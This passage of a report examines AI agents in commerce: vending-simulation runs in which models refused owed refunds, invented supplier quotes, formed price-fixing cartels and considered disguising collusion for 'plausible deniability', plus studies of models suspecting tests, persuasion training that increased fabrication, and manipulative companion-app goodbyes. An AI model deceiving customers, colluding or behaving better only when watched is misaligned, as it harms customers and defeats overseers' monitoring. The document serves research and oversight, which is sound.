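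The researchers also trained Llama on conversations that ended the way the company wanted, and found no clear increase in lying. This is only slightly reassuring, because just 10% of the original conversations had ended that way, so the model had few examples to learn from. Oddly, when the researchers selected training conversations by whether the agent had lied, the model's lies under neutral instructions succeeded about 77% of the time, up from 41%, whether they had selected for lies or for honesty. A developer who counts only how often a model lies would miss this change.

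### A year of selling snacks

KnownLieBench tests short conversations about a single claim, while an agent that runs part of a business makes many decisions over months. *Vending-Bench 2*, from the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs, tests a model on this longer kind of work by having it run a vending machine in a year-long simulation. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, sets prices and deals with customers. Its score is its bank balance at the end of the simulated year.

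The prompt tells the model to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its balance. A competitive version, the Arena, puts several models at the same location and lets them email each other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview prints part of the Arena's prompt, which tells agents to maximise their profits relative to their rivals' and warns that "only the most profitable agents will be allowed to continue operating", while the others face shutdown.

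Refunds lower the agent's balance, and several Claude models avoided paying them. The website Claude World reports that Claude Opus 4.6, tested in February 2026, listed "refund avoidance" in its review of the year as one of its successful strategies and noted that this had saved hundreds of dollars. Its successor, Opus 4.7, received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items and paid none. GPT-5.5 also received hundreds and paid them all, yet it earned more than Opus 4.7 in the Arena. According to an interview with Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson in Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, GPT-5.5 won simply by charging less.

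Agents also lied to suppliers. Claude World reports that Opus 4.6 obtained a 40% discount by telling a supplier that it was a loyal, exclusive customer, when it had ordered from the supplier's competitors. It also cited rival quotes that it had never received. These lies matter for consumers because an agent that invents a competitor's quote to win a discount might also invent a reason to refuse a refund. The lies would hurt other businesses first, though, and cheaper stock might even lower prices in the shop.

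Later versions were not consistently more honest. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported price-fixing but none of the other deception found in recent Claude models. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described a partial return to the old behaviour, including a false claim to a supplier about a cheaper competitor. In July, Claude Opus 5 invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

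By September the problem had appeared in models other than Claude. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that all three models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol was the most profitable of the three and won three of their four Arena games.

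A shop can't assume that an agent will stay honest when its vendor replaces the underlying model. Opus 4.8 did well on KnownLieBench and told no lies that Andon Labs could find, but two months later the next Opus model ignored refund complaints. A vendor could replace the model in a software update that the shop barely notices, so the shop would need to repeat its honesty tests at each update.

### Price-fixing by agents

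Agents can also overcharge customers without telling them anything false. In the Arena, Opus 4.8 agreed with its competitors to raise prices and then charged about 34% more for its main drinks. It also threatened rivals with a price war if they undercut the agreed prices.

Andon Labs also ran Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 through other business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collusion, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. In five Arena runs, though, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did, although it had joined price cartels in an earlier contest.

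Some of these agreements were unstable. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a July contest in which three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, waited for the others to agree, and cut its own price to $2.14. Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so an agent can gain by slightly undercutting the others. Suppose the three machines sell 60 bottles a day in total. At $2.15 each agent sells 20 and earns $13, but an agent that charges $2.14 might sell all 60 and earn $38.40. Customers save one cent a bottle at first, and more only if the other agents respond with further cuts.

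In these cases, the agents proposed their agreements by email, which makes the agreements easier to prove than collusion like that of the German petrol stations' software. A firm that keeps its agent's messages would have the evidence in its own log. An agent might make proof harder by presenting an agreement as something else. In its written reasoning, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later in the same run considered presenting an agreement as "market stabilization", which would give it "plausible deniability".

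Andon Labs noticed that when Opus 4.8 refused to act unethically, it usually wrote about possible penalties, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics and integrity. A model's written reasoning may not reflect why it acts, but a shop agent that avoids collusion only when it expects a penalty may collude wherever it sees no sign of monitoring.

Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude when they competed in the September contest. This is encouraging, but the contest was only four games, and the same models lied to suppliers. A firm can also prevent the simplest form of collusion, whatever the model's character, by giving its pricing agent no way to message competitors, though the agent could still learn to match their prices.

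### Bluffing over the price of rice

A firm might also let its agent negotiate, for example over a discount or an unpaid bill. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of AI agents haggle over cheap groceries such as rice and soap. Each seller had a minimum price and each buyer a maximum. The researchers sometimes told one agent its opponent's limit, while the opponent knew only a likely range for that agent's limit. A judging model scored the informed agent's honesty about its own limit from 0, for outright lies, to 4, for full openness even against its own interest.

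When only they knew both limits, all five models scored between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true. In one example, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 for rice offered it at $1.95 and called this a fair price.

The agents' misleading claims did not win them better deals in this experiment. When only the seller knew both sides' limits, the buyer got more than half of the available gain with every model, and as much as 70% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The uninformed agents opened with tougher offers, and the informed ones conceded more.

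When researchers rewarded a small model, Qwen3-8B, for the money it made in each negotiation, it became a stronger but less honest bargainer. Training the buyer and seller together favoured sellers and reduced the total gain from trade. A firm that trains a sales agent purely on profit might likewise make it more skilled and less honest, and training on clicks or audience approval could carry a similar risk.

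This seems to conflict with the KnownLieBench experiment, in which training for the company's benefit didn't clearly increase lying. One likely reason is that the bargaining model learned from its own profits across many negotiations, whereas the main KnownLieBench training used selected examples, few of which favoured the company. KnownLieBench also included training on live conversations, but only for 50 steps, so its null result is weak evidence that training for profit is safe.

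Standards of honesty are also looser in haggling. Most people expect a seller to conceal the lowest price it would accept, and many human sellers would score no better than 1. But customers don't expect a shop to bluff about whether the law entitles them to a refund. The bargaining results are therefore better evidence of what training for profit can do than of how a refund agent behaves.

### Making lies expensive

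If agents respond to incentives, a market could perhaps make honesty profitable. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated an online marketplace in which GPT-4o played both the sellers and the buyers. Sellers knew the quality of their goods, while buyers saw only the advertised quality and the seller's ratings. The platform fixed the prices. A seller earned $4 on an honest high-quality item, $1 on an honest low-quality item and $6 on a low-quality item advertised as high-quality.

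The researchers then let sellers attach a "warrant" to an advertisement. This is a deposit, $8 for a high-quality claim, that the buyer can win by showing that the claim was false. A challenge costs the buyer $1. If p is the chance of a successful challenge, a dishonest seller who offers a warrant expects to earn:

$6 − $8 × p

This is less than the $4 from honest trade whenever p is above 0.25. Deceived buyers have good reason to challenge because paying the $1 fee gets them $8 back. The chance of losing the deposit could therefore easily exceed 0.25.

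With ratings alone, sellers made an average of 45.8 counterfeit sales per run. With warrants, the number fell to 14.0, even though total sales rose from 357 to about 462. Sellers' profit rose by about a third, and buyers' benefit nearly doubled. Ratings were a weak check partly because the market had a known end. When the researchers asked sellers about their plans, every one intended to exploit the final rounds, when bad reviews could no longer hurt it.

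Warrants worked less well when sellers were told they were in a price war. The researchers sent the sellers messages about aggressive competition, high platform fees or debt. With warrants, counterfeit sales fell to 0.0 per run with the fee messages and 1.0 with the debt messages. With the price war messages, counterfeit sales were 8.0 per run with warrants and 9.8 without, and the results varied so much between runs that this difference could easily be chance.

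Lei and colleagues suggest that a price war squeezes margins and so narrows the advantage of honest trade. But the platform still set the prices, so the messages about pressure changed sellers' decisions without changing how much they could earn by lying. This suggests that agents can respond to a description of commercial pressure as well as to the money itself. Each condition had only five runs, and the runs with pressure also let sellers communicate, so the results do not show whether pressure increased cheating compared with the original market.

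A shop could adapt the idea to refunds by promising customers three times the refund whenever an independent reviewer finds that its agent wrongly refused one. Wrongly keeping a £60 refund would then cost the shop money on average if reviewers caught more than a third of such refusals. The shop would have a reason to correct its agent before any regulator stepped in, but a shop that profits from wrongful refusals is unlikely to make the promise voluntarily.

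### Simulated customers and extreme prompts

No real person lost a refund in any of these experiments, and simulated customers may behave differently from real ones. This seriously limits the findings about detection and trust. It matters less for the findings about how often agents lie, since that rate barely changed with the type of customer on KnownLieBench. Real cases are also messier than benchmark cases because customers lose receipts, misremember dates and sometimes lie themselves. This gives an agent more room for excuses that are neither clearly true nor clearly false.

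The prompts are a bigger problem. Few shops would threaten to shut down a refund agent for earning less than its competitors. Even the KnownLieBench incentive is stronger than a mild reminder about costs, because it is an instruction to avoid a refund that the shop owes. The agent cannot fully obey both that instruction and the shop's policy. It could follow the instruction without inventing a reason, by openly refusing the refund, but the customer still wouldn't get what she is entitled to.

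But models behaved very differently under the same prompt. GPT-5.5 paid every refund when instructed to do whatever it took, and it told no lies on KnownLieBench even when instructed to lie. An agent's behaviour under an extreme prompt is therefore evidence about the model as well as about the person who wrote the prompt. Firms set targets for refund costs, and an employee could easily turn one into an instruction to keep refunds as low as possible without thinking about how an agent will interpret it.

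When Claude ran an earlier shop in Anthropic's office, it had a milder instruction, quoted by Willison in *Project Vend*, to "generate profits" by stocking popular products. Its mistakes there, such as selling below cost, favoured the customers. But that was an older and less capable model, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference in behaviour came from the prompt. A better test would give the same current model a series of prompts, from "follow the policy" through "keep refund costs down" to "avoid refunds by any means", and find the point at which it starts to lie.

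### Models that suspect a test

Many of the models may have realised that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 wrote that it could reasonably skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". A model that reasons this way might treat real customers better. In November, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reported that the newer Claude Fable 5.2 had recalled details from the paper describing the benchmark, took customers' complaints to be test questions and suspected that its trading partners were fake.

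Awareness of being tested can also make a model look better than it is. If it expects a grader to check its honesty, it may tell the truth during the test but lie to customers when deployed. This could partly explain the near-zero scores on KnownLieBench. A model may also suspect a test without saying so. In a study of a different kind of misconduct, Anthropic's external testers asked Claude Mythos Preview to tell real tasks from staged ones. It was right 78% of the time, but it had raised the possibility of a test unprompted in only 12% of cases.

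These results do not show whether agents' awareness of being in a simulation makes the tests overstate or understate misconduct. The Japanese site TechFeed notes that, only days before the reports of Opus 5's conduct in the vending contest, Anthropic described it as having the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings can be true, because the tests differed in length, instructions and how artificial they seemed.

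A model that cheats only when it thinks the customer is fictional should not be excused, partly because it may guess wrong. A real customer who writes in stiff English about an unlikely series of faults can look much like a character in a benchmark. If the agent gives less weight to complaints that seem made up, she may lose a refund.

### Testing agents in real shops

A few AI systems already trade with real customers, but on a small scale. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines with more than 500 human users and over $14,000 of sales, which the company monitored for deception and scams. In the company's newer *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems invent and run their own businesses for profit. One, which sells funeral programmes, had made two sales at a loss of $503, and others had sold nothing. These businesses have made too few sales to show how often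 an agent would cheat people, and none of them resembles a large retailer's refund desk.

An investigator could learn more by sending a retailer's agent 200 test claims, half of them valid. A careless but even-handed agent might refuse 10 valid claims and pay 10 invalid ones. An agent that favours the retailer might refuse 18 valid claims and pay 2 invalid ones. Both agents make 20 mistakes, so their overall accuracy is the same, and the investigator would need to compare the two kinds of mistake to tell them apart.

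A one-sided pattern of errors does not prove deception, because an outdated returns policy could also produce errors in the shop's favour. The investigator would therefore need to repeat the KnownLieBench check by giving the agent the same documents, with no customer and no cost target, and asking whether each refused claim was valid. If the agent answered correctly for 15 of the 18 claims, a bad policy document would not explain most of the refusals.

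The shop could then test whether its own instructions were responsible. It would send half of its requests to an agent with the usual cost target and half to an otherwise identical agent without one. Experienced staff would decide all the cases without seeing either agent's answer. If the first agent wrongly refused 18% of valid claims and the second 10%, the target would probably be the cause. With 100 valid claims in each half, a gap of that size could be due to chance, but a shop with 10,000 requests a month could collect several thousand valid claims within weeks. The agents would also be less likely to detect the test, because nearly all the customers would be real.

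Several shops would have to run such tests before anyone could generalise from them, and the shops that volunteer may be the ones with the most careful instructions. A regulator that can demand records could avoid this bias by collecting the standing instructions of a random sample of refund agents. If almost all the instructions resemble the neutral KnownLieBench prompt, the low rate of false claims under that prompt is the better guide to what customers face. If many contain cost targets like the one in the incentive prompt, customers' treatment will depend heavily on which model each shop has bought.

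## Does optimising for clicks and sales produce manipulation and misinformation?

In the tests of refund agents, most lies followed an instruction to keep costs down. An advertising agent could start making false claims without such an instruction, because it uses more of whatever wording brings clicks or sales.

### One mattress, three advertisements

The mattress company could advertise the same £600 mattress in three ways. The first advertisement gives the price, the firmness and the terms of a 100-night trial. This is persuasion, because it offers reasons that a reader can check and weigh. The second reaches a new father at 3 a.m., after he has searched for help with a baby who won't sleep, and says, "Your family needs you rested. What are you waiting for?" Nothing in it is false, but it is manipulation because it works by making him feel guilty when he is exhausted. The third says "offer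 ends tonight" when the sale has a month to run. This is deception, because the company knows the dates and could correct the claim.

The false deadline is also misinformation. The untested promise of relief from back pain is misinformation too, even if nobody meant it to mislead.

An advertisement can use emotion or urgency without being manipulative. A picture of a sleeping baby appeals to feeling and a genuine deadline hurries people, but readers can take both into account. One rough test for manipulation is whether customers would stand by their choice after learning how the firm had influenced it. The father might not if he learned that the company had waited until 3 a.m. to reach him.

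Manipulation is harder to check for than deception. Software can check "offer ends tonight" against the company's price calendar, but the father's advertisement makes no claim that could be checked against a record. The same words might be harmless at noon to someone replacing an old bed, so a reviewer would need to know who saw them and when.

### How false wording takes over a campaign

Suppose an agent starts by spending 5% of its budget on advertisements with a false deadline, which get 6% more clicks per pound than the honest ones. Every hour, it divides the budget in proportion to the clicks that each version earned in the previous hour, which requires no information about whether the deadline is real. The ratio of spending on false advertisements to spending on honest ones then grows by 6% an hour. The false advertisements take 18% of the budget after a day, 46% after two days and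 95% after 100 hours.

Sales would be a better measure than clicks, since many people who click don't buy. But the mattress company expects only about 500 sales in six weeks, too few to detect a 6% difference between versions. Engineers at Meta chose clicks for the same reason when they trained a model to write Facebook advertisements, as Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*.

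The same calculation would move budget away from the false advertisements every hour if the company deducted points for complaints and cancelled orders, and the deductions outweighed the 6% advantage. Honest wording may also get more clicks even without deductions. The effect of optimisation therefore depends on which wording gets more clicks and which outcomes the firm includes in the score.

A developer can go further and train the model itself on people's responses. The model may then apply what it learned to products it has never advertised. Most experiments on this question study this kind of training rather than an agent that picks among finished advertisements.

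### *Moloch's Bargain*

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two language models to win over customers, voters and social media users, then checked whether the models produced more harmful content. The models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, have about 8 billion parameters each, far fewer than the leading models.

In the sales task, a model read the Amazon description of an electronic product and wrote competing one-paragraph pitches. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 customers who each chose between two pitches. The researchers then trained the first model either on the pitch that most customers chose ("rejection fine-tuning") or on that pitch and also to predict what the customers said about both pitches ("text feedback"). They instructed the model to stay true to the product description. The election task used candidates' biographies in the same way, and the social media task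 used news articles.

The simulated customers were an odd group. The paper's two example personalities are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

The researchers compared each trained model with its untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. GPT-4o checked the sales texts for misrepresentation and the texts from the other two tasks for disinformation. The gain in the table is the trained model's share of the audience's choices minus 50%, in percentage points.

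| Task | Model and training | Gain | Flagged before | Flagged after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.3 | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Sales | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 0.1 | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57.1% |
| Sales | Qwen, text feedback | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% | +39.6% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
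| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.4 | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |

According to the paper's abstract, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that increased sales by 6.3 points raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, while the one that raised misrepresentation by 14.0% increased sales by 5.9 points.

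The election figures in the abstract come from different models. Llama gained the 4.9 points of vote share, while Qwen gained 2.4 points and produced the 22.3% rise in disinformation and a 12.5% rise in populist language. The social media figures do come from the same model, and they show the largest harm in the study. However, Llama's disinformation on social media fell under both training methods, even as the model became more popular.

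In sales, the 14.0% rise is from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more in 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times. In two of those checks it flagged 2.54% both before and after training, so the entire rise comes from the other check.

A repeat of the experiment gives better evidence that Llama became less honest. It replaced the fictional characters with simulated customers described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. With text feedback, Llama's misrepresentation rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, and it was higher after training in all three checks. But election disinformation didn't increase on average with the simulated customers, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly.

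Qwen's sales results don't support the simple explanation that lies win customers. Its misrepresentation rose by the largest percentage in the sales task, but its sales performance barely improved. Perhaps further training of any kind makes a small model slightly less accurate. El and Zou could have tested this by training another model on randomly chosen pitches, but they report no such comparison.

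The checks were also crude. For disinformation, GPT-4o looked for numbers that weren't in the source, so it would miss a false claim without a number. For sales, it looked for text that recommends or excuses unfair or deceptive conduct, which isn't quite the same as checking whether the pitch is true. People agreed with the sales check on 18 of 20 examples, which is reassuring about clear cases. But when only two pitches in a hundred are flagged, a few honest ones flagged by mistake would change the result.

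One example does contain a clearly invented detail. Before training, a pitch for a watch case didn't mention the case's material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it described the case as soft, flexible silicone, which isn't in the product description.

El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people. In 925 choices between a pitch written before training and one written after it, participants preferred the trained model's pitch 520 times (56.2%). The simulated customers preferred it at a similar rate, 55.9%, so they were a good guide to which pitches people like. The experiment did not measure whether people preferred the false pitches, and nobody bought anything or discovered that a claim was untrue. The statistical test also overstates the certainty of the result, because it treated all 925 choices as independent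 although they came from 38 people judging 49 products.

The researchers also tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's commercial service, which rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales task.

### Rewarding a prosecutor for convictions

A newer experiment found a much larger effect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen models act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which made invented evidence easier to identify. After each of three arguments, another AI model playing the juror rated how likely it was to convict. The researchers rewarded the prosecutor almost entirely for raising that rating.

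When they faced a stubborn juror, the AI prosecutors invented about one piece of evidence per case before training and more than six after 100 rounds of it. The behaviour carried over to a task in which the model persuades a buyer to view a house, although the researchers had not trained it on selling houses. This is more relevant to firms, because a model trained on one campaign could behave the same way in the next.

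Logical argument, misrepresentation and pressure to believe were all among the tactics associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, and the reward did not distinguish honest tactics from the others. The models also became worse during training at recognising evidence they had invented, so some of the false evidence was probably misinformation rather than deception.

Wei and colleagues then tried to prevent this. Listing the forbidden tactics in the prompt and training on honest examples both helped at first, but the benefit faded as the models continued to learn from the juror. Some models correctly identified the forbidden tactics in their written reasoning and used them anyway. Teaching a model to spot false evidence made it very good at doing so but hardly reduced its use of forbidden tactics.

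A penalty worked better. Leaving out a small bonus for correct formatting, the new reward was:

final belief − initial belief − 0.3 × number of forbidden tactics used

A penalty now made a forbidden tactic worthwhile only if it raised the juror's belief by more than 30 percentage points. Use of these tactics fell by 55–57%, and by 61–72% in models that had first been trained on honest examples written by a stronger model. The penalty reduced pressure on the juror more than it reduced distortion of the facts.

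The penalty also made the prosecutors less convincing. Without the honest examples, training with the penalty increased their effect on the juror by about 26–27%, compared with about 76% for one model and 132% for the other when they were trained on belief alone. A firm that penalises its agents' false claims may therefore lose customers to one that doesn't.

These reductions may be overstated, because the same model played the juror, imposed the penalties and counted the remaining violations. The prosecutors could have learned partly to avoid detection by that model. After training, a firm would do better to count false claims using a different checker with access to the product file.

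### Goodbyes from companion apps

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, and many earn more when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of 200 short conversations on each app, ending each with a farewell. Two of the researchers then checked the replies for manipulation, such as guilt ("You're leaving already?") or the promise of a secret.

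| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 |
| Talkie | 114 |
| Replika | 62 |
| Character.ai | 53 |
| Chai | 27 |
| Flourish | 0 |

The paper's figure of 37.4% is 374 of the 1,000 replies from the first five apps. Adding Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, lowers the share to 31.2%.

To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. After a neutral reply, participants sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed another 16 seconds. When the chatbot replied that it wanted "to say one more thing" before they left, they sent 3.60 more messages and stayed another 98 seconds. The effect size for the number of messages (the difference in averages divided by the typical spread between people) was 1.31, which is very large. Begging the user not to leave had a smaller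 effect. Participants then sent 0.93 more messages, an effect size of 0.43.

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, while anger led some people to answer cruder replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, about three-quarters of participants repeated that they wanted to leave. The curiosity effect appeared again in a second experiment with 1,160 people, and it was no weaker after five minutes of conversation than after fifteen.

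The most effective tactic, the "one more thing" reply, also carried the least commercial risk. In a further study, 1,137 people read one of the replies and said how they would react. Replies that begged or threatened to restrain the user made people much more likely to say they would quit the app or warn others. The "one more thing" reply made neither more likely, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that tracked only departures and complaints would have little reason to remove it.

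These experiments show that manipulation can raise engagement, but not that optimisation produced the manipulation. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the apps learned these replies from users' responses or whether developers wrote them into the instructions. Flourish's clean record suggests that a company's goals matter, but it is only one app. Goodbyes are also fairly uncommon, appearing in 11% to 23% of real conversations on three services, including Flourish.

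### Facebook advertisements trained on clicks

Jiang and colleagues ran a large field trial on ordinary advertising, using a Meta tool that rewrites advertisers' text. They trained the tool's model on the past performance of Facebook advertisements. For ten weeks in early 2024, they gave 34,849 American advertisers either this model or one that imitated good examples. The model trained on past performance raised the share of views that led to a click from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative increase of 6.7%, or about two more clicks per thousand views.

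The training score had three parts:

predicted appeal − β × departure from the original model − α × length

Here β and α set the strength of two penalties. One keeps the model's writing close to that of the model it started from, which may indirectly discourage wild claims, and the other discourages long text. The formula has no term for truth. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) also leaves truth out of its objective, which is to maximise the difference between the click rate of an AI-written advertisement and that of the human-written one.

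The trial's main results measure clicks and use of the tool, so we can't tell from them whether clearer writing or exaggeration brought the extra clicks. The advertisers also had to select each text before it ran, so they could reject false claims about their own products. They used more versions with the trained model, about 19.9 each instead of 16.8, so they seem to have liked its writing. An agent that runs a campaign by itself would remove this check. Jiang and colleagues suggest that future versions could learn continuously from live results, which would bring the system closer to the hourly cycle in the mattress campaign.

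### Selling inside a chatbot

A chatbot can also adapt its sales pitch to each customer's answers. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) asked 2,012 regular readers to choose an e-book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page and the rest talked to one of five leading AI models.

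| How the service promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% |

Using a chatbot made little difference by itself, but telling it to sell produced a large increase. Labels reduced that increase only slightly, and the reduction could be due to chance. Only 22.3% of people who used the openly persuasive chatbot without labels reported any bias, compared with 14.6% when the chatbot had instructions to hide its aim.

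The models rarely invented claims, and did so only about 3 percentage points more often when describing sponsored books than when describing the others. They mostly praised the sponsored books, linked them to the reader's tastes and raised doubts about the alternatives. Raising doubts was the best predictor of a reader choosing a sponsored book. Even if every sentence is true, a reader who hears warnings only about the unsponsored books gets a false impression of how the books compare. Whether this is manipulation or deception by omission depends on what information the chatbot had about the sponsored books' faults.

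Participants could exchange their book for $1, and those who had used a persuasive chatbot kept it about as often as everyone else. After the researchers explained the experiment, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and by 1 point in the search group. Whether people stand by a choice is a rough test, but by that test the chatbot's influence was mostly acceptable to the people it had influenced. However, the books came from lists of readers' favourites and cost $10 or less, so a bad choice did little harm, whereas a chatbot selling loans could do much more.

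The researchers told the models to persuade, so the experiment shows how models can behave when a firm asks for persuasion, but not whether a shopping agent rewarded for sales would discover the same tactics without being asked. The prosecutors' behaviour makes it plausible that one would.

### When the budget pays for misinformation

A firm can fund misinformation even when its advertisement is true, because its money goes to the site that carries the advertisement. The United Nations' *Strengthening Information Integrity* (2026), written with the campaigning industry group Conscious Advertising Network, describes cheap "made for advertising" sites that exist to attract clicks. One of them, the AI-generated news site Channel3Now, falsely claimed that the attacker in Southport, England, in 2024 was an asylum seeker. The claim spread quickly and riots followed. A parliamentary inquiry later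 found that disinformation amplified by recommendation systems had helped trigger the unrest.

Whether an agent maximises clicks or sales affects how much advertising money junk sites receive. Suppose £1,000 buys a million views on a junk site, which bring 2,000 clicks and two sales. The same money buys 125,000 views on a newspaper's site, which bring 500 clicks and 15 sales. An agent that maximises clicks will choose the junk site, while one that maximises sales will choose the newspaper. But a site full of exciting false stories may have real readers who buy the advertised product, and then even an agent that maximises sales will fund it.

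A United Nations brief warns that when agents buy ad space in milliseconds, firms may be unable to trace which content they funded. This is a reasonable concern about records, but the brief does not measure whether agents fund more misinformation than older ad-buying software, which already sent money to sites that published it.

Fixing this requires different controls from those for false advertisements, because a lawyer who approves every claim about the mattress will never see the sites where the advertisement appears. The company could restrict its agent to a list of approved publishers and ask for a record of every placement. Filters that block sensitive subjects would work less well because they can also block reliable journalism. According to the United Nations, they often take advertising away from news about climate change and content that serves marginalised groups.

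A related problem is that platforms earn money from scam advertisements. Meta has acknowledged that these historically brought in around 3–4% of its revenue, and independent research puts the figure as high as 10%. Scam advertisers intend to deceive, so the figures don't measure how often an honest firm's agent starts making false claims.

### Small effects and large audiences

One could object that these worries are out of proportion, because advertising rarely changes what people do and two more clicks per thousand views is hardly mass manipulation. Fears about AI-driven persuasion in the news also go beyond the evidence. *Reckoning with AI Agents*, by Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert, summarises a 2025 symposium at Oxford where participants discussed personalised manipulation and disinformation, and describes the evidence of actual effects as "limited and mixed".

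The usual answer is that small effects add up, but this is a reason for concern only when the influence harms individual consumers. Over ten million views, two more clicks per thousand make 20,000 more clicks. If a million people received the "one more thing" reply and stayed 82 seconds longer, they would spend about 22,700 more hours in the app. Benefits add up in the same way. If the 20,000 people clicked because the advertisement explained the mattress better, a larger audience means that more people benefit.

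Two other things make small effects more worrying. First, a tactic can become common even if it barely affects each viewer. In the earlier example, a 6% advantage in clicks was enough for false advertisements to take over the campaign. Second, if every mattress company trains its model on clicks, competition may leave each with roughly the customers it had before, while any false claims remain.

An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. The sofa agent that times its credit offers for the end of the month might leave most customers slightly better off and a few with debts they can't repay. Neither the Facebook trial nor the book experiment was designed to find such people.

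### What this means for oversight, and what would settle it

False deadlines are already illegal, and these experiments give no reason to ban them again. The case for relying on existing law is weaker where it assumes that firms will notice and remove what harms customers, because the most effective goodbye message caused no measurable backlash.

The case for new rules is stronger for manipulation that uses true statements. The AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques requires significant harm, and spending 82 more seconds in an app or choosing a different e-book would not meet that threshold. But a broader ban would need a workable way to distinguish the father's advertisement from an ordinary appeal to comfort. Disclosure is a weak substitute for a ban, because labels had little effect in the book experiment.

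The results also support building limits into software instead of relying on instructions. One of the trained sales models invented the silicone case despite being told to stay true to the description, and some of the prosecutors broke rules they could recite. The mattress company could keep a list of approved claims and subtract complaints and returns from its agent's score without retraining a model.

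A trial with real campaigns could measure how much optimising for clicks adds to misinformation. Researchers would randomly assign each firm an agent that maximises clicks, one that maximises clicks minus a penalty for false claims, or one that picks honestly written advertisements at random. Reviewers who didn't know which agent an advertisement came from would check its claims against the product file. To reliably detect a rise as small as the one from 2.28% to 2.60%, the trial would need about 37,000 advertisements per group, compared with the 1,024 pitches in *Moloch's Bargain*.

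Meta may already have enough material for part of this, since its trial covered about 640,000 versions of advertisements. It could let outside reviewers check a random sample from each group for false claims. If the versions from the model trained on clicks were no less accurate than the others, that would be good evidence that ordinary advertising can be optimised safely when advertisers approve the text.

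Measuring manipulation would require following up with customers after the sale. Two months later, researchers could ask buyers whether they still wanted the mattress, tell them how the company had chosen the time and wording of its advertisement, and then offer a free return. If the click-maximising agent's customers were much more likely than other customers to return the mattress, its extra sales would have come partly from influence that people reject once they understand it.

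## How advertising agents can discriminate without being told to

An advertisement can be true and inoffensive and still reach far fewer women than men. Suppose a logistics company tells an agent to fill 50 warehouse jobs as cheaply as possible, and nobody mentions sex, race or age. The campaign could still treat groups unequally through the audience the agent picks, the advertising platform's choice of who in that audience sees the advertisement, or the words, offers and prices that different people get.

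### Picking people who resemble the staff

The agent might start by looking for people who resemble the company's current workers. If 80% of those workers are men, it will probably find mostly men. Deleting the column that records sex may not help much, because people's hobbies, past employers and reading habits partly indicate their sex.

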